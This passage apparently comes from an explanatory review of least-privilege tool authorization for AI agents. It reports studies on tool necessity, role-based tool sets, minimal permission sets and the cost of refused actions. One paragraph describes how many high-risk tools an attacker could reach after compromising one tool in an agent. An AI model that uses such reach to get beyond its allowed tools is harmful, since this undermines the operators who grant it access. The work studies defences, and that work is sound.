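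Nobody had fitted these tool sets to the tasks, so the results show the cost of a poor fit more than the cost of least privilege. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested restriction more directly, by removing tools in a sandbox and checking whether agents could still finish. They define how necessary a tool is for a task as

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

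They used these measurements to design roles, each with its own set of tools, for 325 tasks and 160 tools. The average role had 78.3% fewer tools than an agent with full access, and agents completed 78.2% of the tasks. That rate alone doesn't show how many failures the restriction caused, because agents with every tool would presumably fail some tasks too. The agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

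Luo and colleagues also calculated what share of the high-risk tools an attacker could reach after compromising one tool. In the worst case, that share fell from 100% to 15.9%. They worked this out from a map of which tools' outputs can feed into which others, rather than measuring it with real attacks. Because each link on the map joins only two tools, it could miss dangers that require several tools at once.

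Removing permissions permanently can do more harm than withholding them until a task needs them. *SkillScope* (2026) found that deleting excessive actions from agents' skills substantially hurt legitimate work. When agents could still use those actions for tasks that authorized and required them, they completed all 249 test tasks.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had several minimal sets, each allowing different operations. It recommends showing these alternatives to whoever approves the permission. No formula can choose between them for the approver, who might, for example, prefer access to every file in one folder over access to one type of file everywhere.

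*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should report wrongly refused actions and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. The accounts agent is an easy case by that standard because it needs only three narrow tools and perhaps `convert_invoice`, so refusing it a shell would block almost no legitimate work and add almost no burden for users. A coding agent can hardly work without a shell, and its operator would do better to keep private data and powerful credentials out of the shell's reach than to try to list every safe command.
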